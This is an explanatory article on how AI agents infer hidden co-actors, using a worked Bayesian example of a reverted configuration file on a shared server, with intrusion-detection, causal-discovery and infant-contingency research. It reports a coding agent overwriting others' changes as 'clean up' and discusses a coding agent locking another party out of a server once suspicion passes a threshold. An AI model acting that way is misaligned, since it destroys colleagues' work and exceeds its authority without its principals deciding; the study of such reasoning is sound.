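# How AI agents infer the presence and goals of unseen co-actors

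## What is an unseen co-actor?

An unseen co-actor is a human or artificial agent that changes the environment another agent is acting in, without that agent ever seeing it. The other agent can detect it only through its traces, which are lasting changes such as an edited file, a moved object or an emptied store. AI programs now work for hours at a time on computers they share with people and other programs, so they have to infer from such traces whether another agent is present and what it is trying to do. Psychologists study how people make this kind of inference and how they sometimes infer too much. Machine learning researchers have built systems that perform parts of it.

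A user might ask a coding agent, a program built on a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code, to speed up a web service on a shared server. The agent opens the service's configuration file, raises the number of worker processes from 4 to 8, restarts the service and moves on to other work. Twenty minutes later it reads the file again and finds that the number is back to 4. It has received no messages, and its instructions don't mention anyone else on the machine.

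The agent may have changed the configuration file itself. Perhaps it wrote a script early in the session that copies a template over the file, and the script has just run again. Coding agents sometimes forget their earlier actions because, when a session grows longer than the text the model can take in at once, the software condenses the older part.

An automatic process can also undo a change. Puppet, a tool that administrators use to keep servers in a prescribed state, periodically runs a program called Puppet agent (not an AI agent) on each machine "to revert unwanted changes". According to Puppet's *Man Page*, the program does this every 30 minutes by default. A software fault can have the same effect. In *Agent changes in non-opened file revert on file open*, a support thread for the code editor Cursor, a reply attributes such reversions to a known conflict between the review tab and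 the regular editor, which could make changes vanish when the same file was open in both.

A third possibility is another agent that isn't hostile to the first. *Codex will overwrite any code changes it did not create*, a complaint on OpenAI's developer forum, describes a coding agent that restored files to their previous saved version as "clean up" whenever someone else changed them while it was working. This is one user's account, but it shows how an agent could undo a colleague's work while trying to tidy up.

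Last, an agent that opposes the change may have put the 4 back on purpose. In all these cases, the coding agent finds the same number in the file.

### Agents, goals and probabilities

Loosely, an agent is something that perceives its surroundings and chooses actions to bring about some outcomes rather than others. It is unclear whether Puppet qualifies, and the formal definitions under "How can an agent be told from a mechanism?" disagree on cases like it. An agent's policy is the rule, written down or not, that determines what it does next based on what it has observed. Its reward is a number that measures how well things are going by the agent's own standard. In reinforcement learning, which trains programs by trial and error, a designer specifies the reward and training adjusts the policy to collect more of it. A coding agent usually receives no reward while it works, so "goal" is the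 more natural word for what it pursues, as it is for people.

Knowing a co-actor's policy is different from knowing its goal. Someone who has watched the number return to 4 five times can predict the sixth time without knowing why it happens. Knowing the reason helps when circumstances change. If the co-actor keeps the number low to save memory, adding memory to the server might stop the reversions, but someone who had only seen the past reversions would have no reason to expect that.

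The coding agent cannot look up the cause because it works under partial observability, meaning it sees only part of the state of its environment. It can read the configuration file, but it may lack permission to list other users' processes, and it was not looking when the number changed. So it has to weigh the possible causes.

Suppose that, from its general knowledge of servers, the agent assigns a probability of 20% to its own forgotten script, 60% to an automatic process, 16% to another agent that isn't working against it and 4% to one that is. (The figures are invented.) These are its prior probabilities, which it holds before considering a given piece of evidence. It then checks everything it has run and rules out its own script. If the check has no bearing on the other causes, their probabilities rise proportionally to 75%, 20% and 5%. These are the posterior probabilities, which it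 should hold after considering the evidence. The probability of an opponent has risen by a quarter because the agent ruled out another explanation, although it learned nothing about any opponent.

Developers can also write a prior into an agent's instructions. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex*, a guide to one of the company's earlier coding models, recommends a prompt that forbids the agent to revert changes it did not make, "since these changes were made by the user". If the agent notices unexpected changes while working, it must stop immediately and ask the user how to proceed. Attributing the changes to the user will nearly always be right on a laptop with one owner, but on a shared server it leaves out most of the actors that could have made them. Stopping to ask is sensible whoever made the change.

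### Five questions in one

"Who did this?" sounds like a single question. It contains at least five:

- Is there another agent at all?
- How many are there?
- Who are they?
- What do they want?
- Does what they want have anything to do with the agent whose work they changed?

Answering one of these questions can leave the others open. In studies of Wikipedia, for example, everyone agreed that other agents were present but disagreed about what they were doing. Wikipedia uses bots, small programs that carry out repetitive maintenance, and they sometimes undo each other's edits. *Even Good Bots Fight* (2016) examined ten years of edits in 13 language editions and concluded that conflict arises even among benevolent bots. *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (2018) sorted these reverts by the bots' tasks. In English-language articles, 45%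 of the reverts repaired double redirects, in which one page forwards the reader to another that forwards them again. Another 49% maintained links between language editions. The study identified 1.39% as fights, though it acknowledges that it may have missed some. In every case one bot had undone another's edit, but the great majority of these reverts did not reflect a dispute.

The coding agent could make the opposite mistake and imagine a rival when only Puppet is running. Asking "who?" is still useful then, because an administrator wrote the rule that Puppet enforces, possibly months ago, and can explain the 4 or change it. The reversion indirectly reflects that person's intention, even though nobody else is active on the server at that moment.

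Counting unseen agents matters because several can look like one. If three agents each restore the file once, for unrelated reasons, the result resembles the work of a single persistent opponent. *Structural Inference under Hidden Agents* (2026), which studies moving objects that influence one another when some are hidden, treats the number of hidden agents as a separate problem. The method applies a different model for each count from zero to five, then keeps the count whose model best predicts the visible agents.

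An agent can just as easily learn who a co-actor is without learning its goal, or the reverse. A server log might show that the account "deploy2" changed the file, but not why. Or the number might return to 4 after every change while the rest of the file stays the same. The coding agent then knows fairly well what the other party is trying to maintain, but not who it is.

The question of whether the goal concerns the coding agent is probably the easiest to skip, because the word "opposed" covers both cases. An agent told to save memory will undo any increase in workers, no matter who made it, because its goal conflicts only with the change. An agent that wanted the coding agent to fail would also change the number back to 4, so a single reversion isn't enough to tell the two apart. But this agent would then look for other work by the coding agent to spoil.

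Damage does not show that agents' goals differ, because agents with the same goal can also fail to cooperate. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) calls this miscoordination and reserves "conflict" for failures to cooperate between agents with different goals. For example, two agents that both want the web service to stop crashing can repeatedly revert each other's edits if one adds workers and the other removes them.

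### Hidden variables, visible partners and watchers

Many hidden things affect an agent's work without being co-actors. *How a minimal learning agent can infer the existence of unobserved variables* (2019) describes a learner that tries to predict the outcomes of experiments on objects. The outcomes depend on properties such as size, shape or composition, which the learner does not receive as data and has to arrive at as concepts of its own. On the server, a disk quota would be a hidden variable of this kind. Writes beyond the quota fail for everyone, and once the agent has worked out the limit, it can plan around it. A co-actor, however, may change its behavior in response to the agent's. If the agent makes the configuration file read-only, a co-actor with sufficient rights may lift the protection. This distinction is not absolute, since an automatic process can also restore a file's permissions.

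A visible partner with a hidden goal poses a different problem, because the observer knows that the partner exists and can watch it act. People infer such goals through theory of mind, the capacity to attribute beliefs, goals and intentions to others and use them to predict behaviour. In *Mathematical Models of Theory of Mind*, Patrício and Jamshidnejad (2022) describe an "observer agent" that has to estimate the beliefs, goals and emotions of an "observed agent" from outside. In their model, these can change within seconds or minutes, while preferences and personality last for months or years and take several meetings to infer. An observer reasoning about an unseen co-actor seeks the same kind of knowledge with much less evidence. The observer may never have met the co-actor, and has to infer both its existence and its goals from the same evidence.

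A passive observer watches but changes nothing directly. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025) describes an office in which an agent wants a watcher to learn which doors are unlocked, although the watcher cannot see the doors or the area around them. The agent takes a longer route through the hidden area and reappears at a spot from which the watcher can infer that two of the doors must be open. Any influence the watcher has on the office comes through the agent's decision to take the detour.

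An administrator who only reads the server's logs is not yet an unseen co-actor, and the coding agent could not infer the administrator's presence from altered files. The agent might still behave differently because it suspects that someone is reading the logs. The administrator becomes an unseen co-actor once they change something themselves, such as restoring a value to 4.

### Shared codebases, markets and websites

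In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues described groups of advanced AI agents at work as relatively rare. By August 2026, Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reported that agents were taking on more tasks in shared codebases, markets and other social systems, and that an increase in real encounters between them was imminent. Anthropic had also run an experiment in which agents worked on the same server without knowing about one another, which is described under "What do current AI agents conclude when their work is disturbed?".

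In *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) that AI agents had submitted to 2,807 repositories. In 40.2% of the repositories, at least two of these requests were open at once, and 79.4% of all the requests overlapped with another. This is a loose measure of agents working at the same time, since a request may stay open for days awaiting review while no agent works on it. When Xu and colleagues tried to combine one overlapping pair from each sampled repository, the changes conflicted in 19.8% of pairs from the same agent product and 41.7% of pairs from different products. Most of the files in conflict were source code, and the category that includes configuration files, like the one on the server, made up only 4%.

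The same product had written both requests in 99.5% of the overlapping pairs. A coding agent that suspects it is not alone in a repository should therefore first consider that the other actor is another run of its own software, quite possibly one that the same person started. OpenAI's *Prompting*, an advice page for users of its Codex agent, allows several sessions at once but recommends that no two of them modify the same files, which leaves the user responsible for preventing such overlap.

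In a market, the traces are prices and stock levels. A purchasing agent that finds the last seats gone learns little more than that somebody bought them. Visits to a website often reveal very little about the visitor. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) surveyed public information on 30 agent products and found that 21 have no documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI, though some may do so without documenting it. Only 7 publish stable identifiers and network addresses that a website can use to recognize them. Another 6 send a browser label like Chrome's and connect from residential or local addresses, so their visits resemble a person's.

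OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent attached a cryptographic signature to each request, which a website can check against a published key to identify the caller. Another agent using the same site does not see the signature, only that an appointment slot has disappeared.

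## When does an unexplained change point to another agent?

An unexplained change points to another agent only as far as an agent was more likely to produce it than the other possible causes were. The configuration file on the shared server shows how to work this out. Suppose that one of four causes, and only one, is at work there: a script that the coding agent has forgotten, an automatic process such as Puppet, another agent that isn't working against it ("neutral" for short), or a hostile agent. Before the number goes back to 4, the coding agent assigns them probabilities of 30%, 50%, 18% and 2%. (These figures are invented, as are all the later ones for the server.)

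Next it needs the likelihood of the reversion under each cause, meaning the probability that the number would return to 4 within those twenty minutes if that cause were at work. A hostile agent gets 50%, because undoing the change is an obvious way to hinder the coding agent. An automatic process gets 10%, since most such processes never touch this file. The script and the neutral agent get 5% each. Bayes' rule combines the two sets of numbers:

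posterior of a cause = (its prior × its likelihood) / (the sum of prior × likelihood over all causes)

For the hostile agent the product is 0.02 × 0.50 = 0.010. The four products add up to 0.084, so the posterior is 0.010 / 0.084, or about 12%.

The coding agent sets the number to 8 again, and a few minutes later it finds the number back at 4. The likelihoods change because each possible cause is now assumed to have restored the file once already. An automatic process that did so probably manages this file, so its likelihood rises to 50%. The forgotten script's likelihood drops to 2%, because the coding agent has done nothing since then that would start it. The likelihood is 20% for a neutral agent and 70% for a hostile one.

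| Cause | Prior | Likelihood of first reversion | Posterior | Likelihood of second reversion | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own script | 30% | 5% | 18% | 2% | 1% |
| Automatic process | 50% | 10% | 60% | 50% | 73% |
| Neutral agent | 18% | 5% | 11% | 20% | 5% |
| Hostile agent | 2% | 50% | 12% | 70% | 21% |

Two reversions have made a hostile agent ten times as probable as before, and an automatic process is still by far the best explanation.

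The likelihood ratio shows how much each reversion contributed. It is the probability of an observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. The first reversion was five times as probable under a hostile agent as under an automatic process (50% against 10%), so it multiplied the odds between them by 5, from 1:25 to 1:5. The second had a ratio of only 1.4 and moved the odds to about 1:3.6. A third would probably change them even less, because by then the coding agent would be nearly certain to see another reversion under either hypothesis, and an observation that is equally probable under both doesn't change the odds between them. Even if further reversions ruled out the script and the neutral agent, the probability of a hostile agent would rise no higher than 22%.

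Repetition is good evidence against one-off causes, but it does little to distinguish a persistent mechanism from a persistent enemy, because either would keep causing changes. To tell them apart, the coding agent has to find something they would do differently. That usually means changing something and watching the response, since, as *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021) points out, observation alone does not in general reveal what causes what. The section "How can an agent be told from a mechanism?" covers such tests.

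### Base rates and selective attention

The conclusion also depends on the priors, which are easy to overlook. If the coding agent had started by treating the four causes as equally probable, the same two reversions would have raised the probability of a hostile agent to 85% instead of 21%.

Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999) explains this error with a medical test. The test is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because healthy people are so numerous that false positives far outnumber true ones.

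Axelsson then applied the same reasoning to software that watches computers for intruders. Such software can raise a false alarm, by inferring an agent or hostility that isn't there, or it can miss one that is. Axelsson imagined a small installation that writes a million log records a day, 20 of which come from intrusions. Even if the software caught every intrusion, it would have to limit false alarms to 1 in 100,000 harmless records for two thirds of its alarms to be real. With a false alarm on 1 in 1,000, about 2% would be real. Axelsson expected the person on duty to soon learn to ignore the alarms.

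An agent with accurate priors can also go wrong by using a biased sample of evidence. A coding agent tends to notice the changes that interfere with its work, and it may never look at the rest. Suppose it has edited 40 files, and harmless causes have a 2% chance of reverting each one. It finds one reverted and concludes that a harmless explanation had only a 2% chance of producing this. That would be right if it had picked that file beforehand. But it would have been just as struck by a reversion in any of the other 39, and if the files are independent, the chance that harmless causes revert at least one is 55%. Even if a hostile agent were certain to revert at least one file, the likelihood ratio in favor of that explanation would be less than 2.

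Looking at the harmless changes as well can shift the odds considerably. If the coding agent lists everything that changed on the server in the same minute, it may find that dozens of files it had never touched also went back to an earlier version. Say this is ten times as probable under an automatic process as under an agent with a grudge. The odds of a grudge against an automatic process then fall from 1:3.6 to 1:36. An agent that looked only at the harmful changes would miss this evidence, and criminal investigators can make a similar mistake. *Reasonable Doubt from Unconceived Alternatives* (Jellema, 2022) gives the example of police who consider only one suspect throughout and don't look for evidence of others. A court that learns of this has reason to suspect that they missed someone.

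### Causes missing from the list

The calculation forces the four posteriors to add up to 100%, even if all four causes explain the evidence badly or the true cause isn't among them.

*New theory about old evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2015) describes a food inspector who at first considers only two explanations for her test results. She assumes that 1% of dishes carry salmonella in a kitchen that takes the required precautions, and 20% in one that doesn't. All five dishes she orders test positive. A careless kitchen is more than three million times as likely to produce this result as a careful one, so if she considered the two equally probable before, she should now be practically certain that the kitchen is careless. But even a careless kitchen would produce five infected dishes only about 3 times in 10,000. She therefore considers a third possibility, that her test strips are contaminated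 and would turn positive on anything.

The coding agent's list has a similar gap, because all four causes assume that something changed the file back, and perhaps nothing did. Many web services run on two identical servers, and a connection may reach either one. If the coding agent edited the file on one machine and later read it on the other, it would find a 4 that had been there all along. Suppose the agent gives this possibility a prior of 5%, reduces the other priors in proportion, and assumes a 50% chance of reading the wrong machine each time. After two "reversions", the mix-up becomes the second most probable cause, at 28%, and the probability of a hostile agent falls from 21% to 15%. Fitelson and Thomason (2008), in *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore*, argue more generally that a Bayesian can't always neglect even very implausible alternatives.

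An agent can easily add a cause to its list once someone has thought of it, but accounting for causes nobody has thought of is harder. In principle, the agent could add a "catch-all", the hypothesis that none of the listed causes is the true one. Jellema argues that there is usually no sensible way to assign the probabilities this requires. In an example borrowed from the philosopher Dellsén, someone comes home to a broken lock and overturned furniture. A burglary makes this mess probable, but how probable "something other than a burglary" makes it depends on what the other thing was.

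The prior probability of an unlisted hypothesis is hard to set. *The Bayesian "catch-all" factor* (2014) reproduces an exchange in which the statistician Lindley was content to set aside some probability ε for other hypotheses and reason about the rest. His colleague Barnard replied that ε "may be anything up to 1" and that the choice of letter "has an emotional significance", since mathematicians use ε for very small quantities. The size of ε matters because, according to *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem*, if someone has reason to think that an unlisted alternative is at least as plausible as the best listed one, the listed one can't be more probable than about one half.

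Wenmackers and Romeijn propose to include the catch-all but leave its probability open. The ratios between the probabilities of the listed causes don't depend on it, so the coding agent can still conclude that an automatic process is about 3.6 times as probable as a hostile agent, without committing to 73% and 21%. If it thinks of a new cause, it takes that cause's probability from the catch-all, and the old ratios stay the same. To make a decision, though, the agent needs the probability of hostility itself. It can at least treat 21% as an upper limit, provided "hostile agent" on the list covers every kind of hostile agent, because any probability given to unlisted causes lowers the probability of every listed one.

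### Signs of an unobserved cause

An agent can't search for missing causes every time something changes, so it needs a sign that its list of causes is incomplete. One such sign is surprise. The inspector's two hypotheses together gave her results a probability of about 1 in 6,000. The four causes on the server gave the two reversions a probability of about 1 in 29, which is much less surprising. *Active Causal Structure Learning with Latent Variables* (2024) describes a robot that adds a hidden variable to its model only if its observations are surprising enough for it to reject its current model. By contrast, *Enhancing Language Model Rationality with Bi-Directional Deliberation Reasoning* (2024) gave a language model an opponent's past moves and a list of possible hidden states, and had it select the most probable state. A model that follows such an instruction will name one of the states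 even when none of them fits.

Besides surprise, Jellema suggests looking at how thorough the investigation was, how good the evidence is and how complicated the case is. A coding agent has fairly good grounds for trusting its list of possible explanations if the server is simple and it has read the schedule of automatic jobs and the login records. If it can read only the configuration file, it has little reason to trust the list, even if the percentages it assigns look neat.

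*How a minimal learning agent can infer the existence of unobserved variables* describes a simple learning program that came close to inferring unobserved causes without being given a list of candidates. The program could perform six experiments on 27 objects, such as weighing an object or holding it near an electric charge. The objects were identified to it only by number. Three hidden properties (mass, size and charge) determined the results, each of them in two of the experiments. The program earned a reward whenever it predicted a result correctly. Between the objects and the predictions it had a middle layer of nine labels that meant nothing at first. After five million rounds it predicted at least 90% of the results correctly, and it had come to use the labels for values such as "heavy" or "positively charged". The researchers could count the hidden properties from the connections that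 had formed, and the average count over 20 such programs was 3.00, with a standard deviation of 0.32.

In another test, the researchers withheld all feedback on one combination of object and experiment. A version without the middle layer could only guess and was right a third of the time. The version with labels was right 69% of the time on average, though results varied widely (a standard deviation of 25 percentage points). It took longer to learn the ordinary task than the simpler version, which needed only about 10,000 rounds.

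This is still far from inferring a co-actor. The researchers fixed the number of labels in advance at exactly the number needed, and preliminary tests suggested that fewer would have seriously hampered the learner. Repeating an experiment on the same object always gave the same result. And unlike a co-actor, mass doesn't react to the learner. But one condition in the study also applies to the server. The researchers made sure that each hidden property affected more than one experiment, because otherwise its label would just have copied the result. Likewise, an enemy inferred from a single reverted file adds little to the fact that the file was reverted. The inference becomes useful when it explains several events that would otherwise seem unrelated, for example if the file reverts, a test process dies and a backup disappears, each within a minute of a login from the same account.

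### Caution and retaliation

A probability of 21% doesn't yet determine what the coding agent should do. That depends on what the two kinds of error would cost. Let p be the probability that a hostile agent is at work, C_fa the cost of a false alarm and C_miss the cost of a miss, with correct decisions costing nothing. If the agent acts on its suspicion, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, and its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_fa. If it does nothing, its expected cost is p × C_miss. Acting is the cheaper option when p × C_miss is larger than (1 − p) × C_fa, which rearranges to

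p > C_fa / (C_fa + C_miss)

The coding agent might save a copy of its work and ask the user before touching the file again. If these precautions waste 1 unit of time and effort when the suspicion is false, and failing to take them does 20 units of harm when the enemy is real, they are worth taking once the probability of an enemy exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. The prior of 2% was below this threshold, but a single reversion raised the probability above it.

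Retaliation might mean locking the other party out of the server. If that party is a colleague's agent or the company's own maintenance software, the harm could be considerable, say 10. Failing to lock out a hostile agent would do less harm, say 5, because the coding agent has already saved its work. The threshold for retaliation is now 10/(10 + 5), or about 67%, so a suspicion of 21% justifies caution but not retaliation.

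The two thresholds also determine how strong the evidence has to be. Kaplow (2013), in *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules*, showed that various legal rules amount to imposing liability or a prohibition when the strength of the evidence exceeds some value. If the prior probability of hostility is 2%, the evidence has to multiply the odds of hostility by about 2.5 to justify caution and by 98 to justify a lockout. The two reversions multiplied them by about 13, which is enough for caution but not for a lockout. Courts require even more certainty than is needed for a lockout. Jellema cites proposals to convict only if the probability of guilt is at least 0.9, 0.95 or 0.99. By the formula above, a threshold of 0.99 implies that a wrongful conviction is 99 times as bad as a wrongful acquittal.

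By the same arithmetic, an agent should raise many false alarms if misses would be very harmful. Some psychologists think people evolved to perceive agents where there are none for this reason (see "Do people infer hidden agents too readily?"). But the formula justifies only the precaution it was calculated for, not a belief in the enemy. An agent that backs up its files at 21% should still think there is probably no enemy, and it should treat the backup as a precaution, not as further evidence of danger.

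The rule also assumes that the probabilities are calibrated, as *Cost-Sensitive Learning* stresses. When the coding agent estimates a 21% chance that a hostile agent is involved, one should turn out to be involved about 21% of the time. If the true rate is 2%, the coding agent's precautions do more harm than good. The agent also needn't make every decision immediately. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that responding to every alarm is expensive, while ignoring them all makes the detector useless, and it analyzes policies that use waiting time to decide on the response.

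### Are the priors arbitrary?

The 2% is a guess. Nobody has counted the hostile agents on servers like this one, and a different number would have given a different answer.

If the other three causes keep their proportions, two reversions multiply the odds of hostility by about 13, whatever the prior. Caution is then justified for any prior above about 0.4%, and a lockout only for a prior above about 14%. The agent needs only a rough estimate of the prior for this decision, since it should be cautious but not impose a lockout whether the prior is 1% or 10%.

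Some principled ways of choosing a prior fall outside that range, though. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that theories with hidden goals deserve low priors because they are longer. Each extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its prior, so ten extra bits to describe goals divide it by 1,024. The argument is about an AI system's theories of the world in general. If the coding agent applied it here and divided the automatic process's 50% by 1,024, the probability of hostility would start at about 0.05% and reach only 0.6% after two reversions, too low to justify even caution. This seems too dismissive for a shared server, because a description of the server that includes its user accounts already has agents in it, and one more may add very little length. The argument is stronger where nothing else suggests that an agent could be present.

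A better remedy is to measure the probabilities. Axelsson called those in the intrusion example subjective and wanted later work to derive them from observed frequencies or from a model of how intrusions happen. A company could do the same for its servers by tracing a sample of unexplained reversions to their causes. It would still have to decide which cases to count, as Wenmackers and Romeijn note about base rates in general. The rate may be quite different for all servers, servers where several coding agents work, and previously attacked servers, and the server in question can belong to all three groups. Figures like Xu and colleagues' on overlapping pull requests help set the prior for a neutral agent in a busy repository, but they don't measure how often an agent is hostile.

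Priors matter less as evidence comes in only if the evidence distinguishes between the hypotheses, and here it mostly doesn't. The coding agent started with odds of 1:25 for a hostile agent over an automatic process. A more suspicious observer might start at 1:1. After the same two reversions, the suspicious observer is at 7:1 and has grounds for a lockout, while the coding agent is at 1:3.6 and doesn't. If both causes predict every further reversion equally well, seeing the number return to 4 a hundred more times would bring the two no closer to agreement.

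## How can an agent be told from a mechanism?

The coding agent can't distinguish Puppet from an opponent by observing more reversions, so it has to find something that an agent would do and a mechanism wouldn't. It could compare how well a goal-based description and a purely mechanical one predict what has happened so far. It could change what the suspected agent's actions achieve and see whether the suspect adapts. Or it could interact with the suspect and look for a response.

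### Goals or rules

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described three stances people can take to predict what a thing will do. People taking the physical stance reason from the laws of physics and the thing's physical makeup. Those taking the design stance reason from what it was built to do. Those taking the intentional stance treat it as a rational agent and work out what it would do given its beliefs and desires. On this view, calling something an agent makes sense to the extent that the intentional stance helps to predict what it does.

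Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare a falling stone with the Go program AlphaGo. Saying that the stone "wants" to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, which Newton's laws predict directly. But a mechanical description of AlphaGo's move-picking network is mostly a long list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a good deal.

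They then turned the choice of stance into a calculation, leaving out the design stance. They call a system a "device" if a rule from inputs to outputs describes it, and an "agent" if a goal does, on the assumption that it usually picks the best action for that goal. If both are equally probable beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behavior) = P(behavior | agent) / (P(behavior | agent) + P(behavior | device))

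where each likelihood is an average over many possible goals or rules.

In one test, a triangle moves around a grid with walls and four colored balloons. It can be described as an agent, whose goal is to reach one of the balloons, or as a device, whose next move depends only on its last move and on what is in the cell ahead. Even with that limit, the device could follow any of more than 100 trillion rules. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device description made its path over 200 million times as probable as the agent description did. When it went straight to a balloon, the agent description made the path about 940 times as probable. That ratio was almost 100,000 when the triangle took 66 steps to a balloon it could have reached in 36, because a simple reactive rule would have been very unlikely to reach it at all.

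These judgments depend on which goals and rules the observer considers. One triangle headed for a balloon and then turned toward another. A device explained this path better than an agent with a single fixed goal, but once Orseau and colleagues allowed occasional changes of goal, an agent explained it much better than a device. Another triangle chose each of 100 steps at random, and the observer gave a 92% probability that it was a device, though neither description fitted the path well. The observer did not consider the simple hypothesis that all four directions are equally likely at every step, which makes the path about 20 times as probable as the device description does.

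An observer who allows any goal has the opposite problem, because every behavior fits some goal. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) point out in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that a rock could be said to have the goal of convincing all observers that it is a rock. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) avoids this problem by measuring goals over a set of variables that can exclude the system's own actions. On the server, an observer would test for the goal "few running workers" rather than "write a 4 into this file", which fits anything that restores the file. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) instead uses the ratio of a policy's probability under a more goal-directed way of sampling policies to its probability under a less goal-directed way.

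The goal an action suggests also depends on what the agent believes. Someone who restores the 4 may want few workers, or may want many and believe that the 8 was a typing error. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) therefore attributes to a system a single state that combines goals and beliefs. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) examines a system's internal dynamics rather than comparing predictions. It checks whether those dynamics are consistent with having beliefs about hidden states and taking the best action given those beliefs. An observer who has only traces can't run this check because it requires a model of the system's internals.

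None of this helps the coding agent much if it only watches, because it would see the same reversions whether a template was being copied or another agent wanted few workers.

### The mouse and the cheese

In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Kenton, Kumar and colleagues raise two objections to the comparison in *Agents and Devices*. First, if a system only ever makes one choice between left and right, describing its behavior directly is so short that describing it in terms of a goal couldn't be shorter. Second, the comparison is based only on what a system actually does, and a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe behaves just as if it were trying to stop the water.

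Kenton and colleagues instead define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. The rock wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent. A firm that sets its prices to maximize profit is an agent because it would change them if it learned its customers had become more sensitive to price.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it goes the way it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. Going right gets the mouse the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30, so it should go right.

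An ordinary causal graph of this has three variables: the mouse's decision D, its position X, and whether it gets the cheese, U. The arrows run D → X → U. The graph would look the same if D were the direction a gust of wind pushed a ball. Kenton and colleagues show the difference with a "mechanised" causal graph, which adds to each variable a second one for the rule that produces it. The rule for X is the slip probability, set by p; the rule for U is the location of the cheese, set by q; and the rule for D is the mouse's policy.

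If the experimenter lowers q to 0.1 and the mouse learns this over many trials, it switches to going left, which is now the better choice, with a 0.70 probability of reaching the cheese. It also switches if q stays at 0.9 and p drops to 0.25, because it would then usually slide the wrong way. The graph therefore gets arrows from both p and q to the mouse's policy. The wind would blow as before, so its rule would get no arrows. The mouse must have a chance to notice the change. If the experimenter moved the cheese in a single trial, after the mouse had formed a habit, the mouse couldn't adapt and the test would fail to identify it as an agent.

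The discovery algorithm draws these arrows without knowing in advance which variable belongs to an agent:

1. It takes each pair of variables, including the rules, holds all the others fixed and varies one of the pair. If the other changes, it draws an arrow.
2. It looks for arrows between rules that mark something an agent values for its own sake. Suppose the experimenter makes the cheese independent of where the mouse stands. The mouse then stops adapting to the ice, so its position mattered to it only as a means. Its response to q doesn't depend on any further effect of getting the cheese, so the algorithm labels that arrow "terminal". A terminal arrow must also vanish when the mouse's choice no longer affects anything.
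3. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow points to its rule, and a goal if a terminal arrow leaves its rule. Decisions and goals that terminal arrows connect belong to the same agent.

*Discovering Agents* proves that this procedure recovers the correct structure, but only under demanding assumptions. The experimenter must know and measure all the relevant variables, and be able to set both the variables and their rules at will. The agents must learn of each change and respond to it optimally, and they may not switch between equally good policies for no reason. When agents share a goal, as a person and a helpful robot might, the algorithm counts them as one agent. It can also overlook an agent whose choice benefits it only through a change in another agent's policy.

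The coding agent meets few of these conditions. It doesn't know all the variables, can set only a few of them, and can't ensure that a co-actor notices a change. But it can still try one intervention of the same kind.

### A probe on the server

So far, restoring the configuration file has also returned the number of workers to 4. Suppose the service reads additional settings files from the same directory, and these override the main one. The coding agent now leaves the 4 in the main file and puts the 8 in a new file, so restoring the main file no longer affects the number of workers. A process that copies a template over the main file will keep doing so, while an agent that wants 4 workers has a reason to remove the new file too.

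The coding agent estimates how probable the removal is under each cause. Its own script gets 2%. An automatic process gets 5%, because some tools delete every file they don't recognize. A neutral agent gets 10%, since most such agents would have no interest in this setting, and a hostile agent gets 60%.

| Cause | After two reversions | Likelihood of removal | If the new file is gone | If it is still there |
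|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own script | 1% | 2% | under 1% | 1% |
| Automatic process | 73% | 5% | 22% | 83% |
| Neutral agent | 5% | 10% | 3% | 6% |
| Hostile agent | 21% | 60% | 75% | 10% |

A hostile agent is 12 times as likely as an automatic process to remove the new file, whereas the ratio for the second reversion was only 1.4. If the file is removed, the probability of hostility rises to 75%, above the 67% that would justify locking the other party out. If it survives, the probability drops to 10%, which is still enough to justify backups. By these figures, the file has about a one in six chance of disappearing, so the coding agent will most likely end up less suspicious than before.

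The weakest estimate here is the 10% for a neutral agent. If the only neutral agent likely to be on this server has instructions to save memory, it would remove the new file as readily as an enemy would. With 60% for both, the probability of hostility after a removal is 64%, which no longer justifies a lockout. The probe separates something that pursues an outcome from something that restores a file well, but it gives much less evidence about why the outcome matters to a co-actor. It can also offend a colleague who lowered the number on purpose, because the new file would look like an attempt to get around them.

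### Waiting for an answer

The new file might also disappear by coincidence soon after the coding agent creates it. To judge whether it did, the agent needs to know how often files disappear when it has done nothing. Infants seem to solve a similar problem when they work out whether something is responding to them. *Detecting contingencies* (Butko and Movellan, 2010) describes a 1972 experiment in which the psychologist John Watson gave two-month-olds a mobile above their cribs. Some infants could make it turn by moving their heads, while others had a mobile that followed a recording. After four daily sessions and about 200 responses on average, those who controlled their mobile were cooing and smiling at it.

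Watson and Movellan later seated ten-month-olds in front of a robot with a box for a head. It responded to the sounds of half the infants. For each of the others, it replayed what it had done for a matched infant, so both groups experienced the same lights, sounds and movements. The infants whose robot responded made five times as many sounds as the others, and when it turned, they looked in the direction it faced. One boy made seven sounds in the first 43 seconds, pausing after each. Most people who watch the video think he understood by the third or fourth sound that the robot was responding to him.

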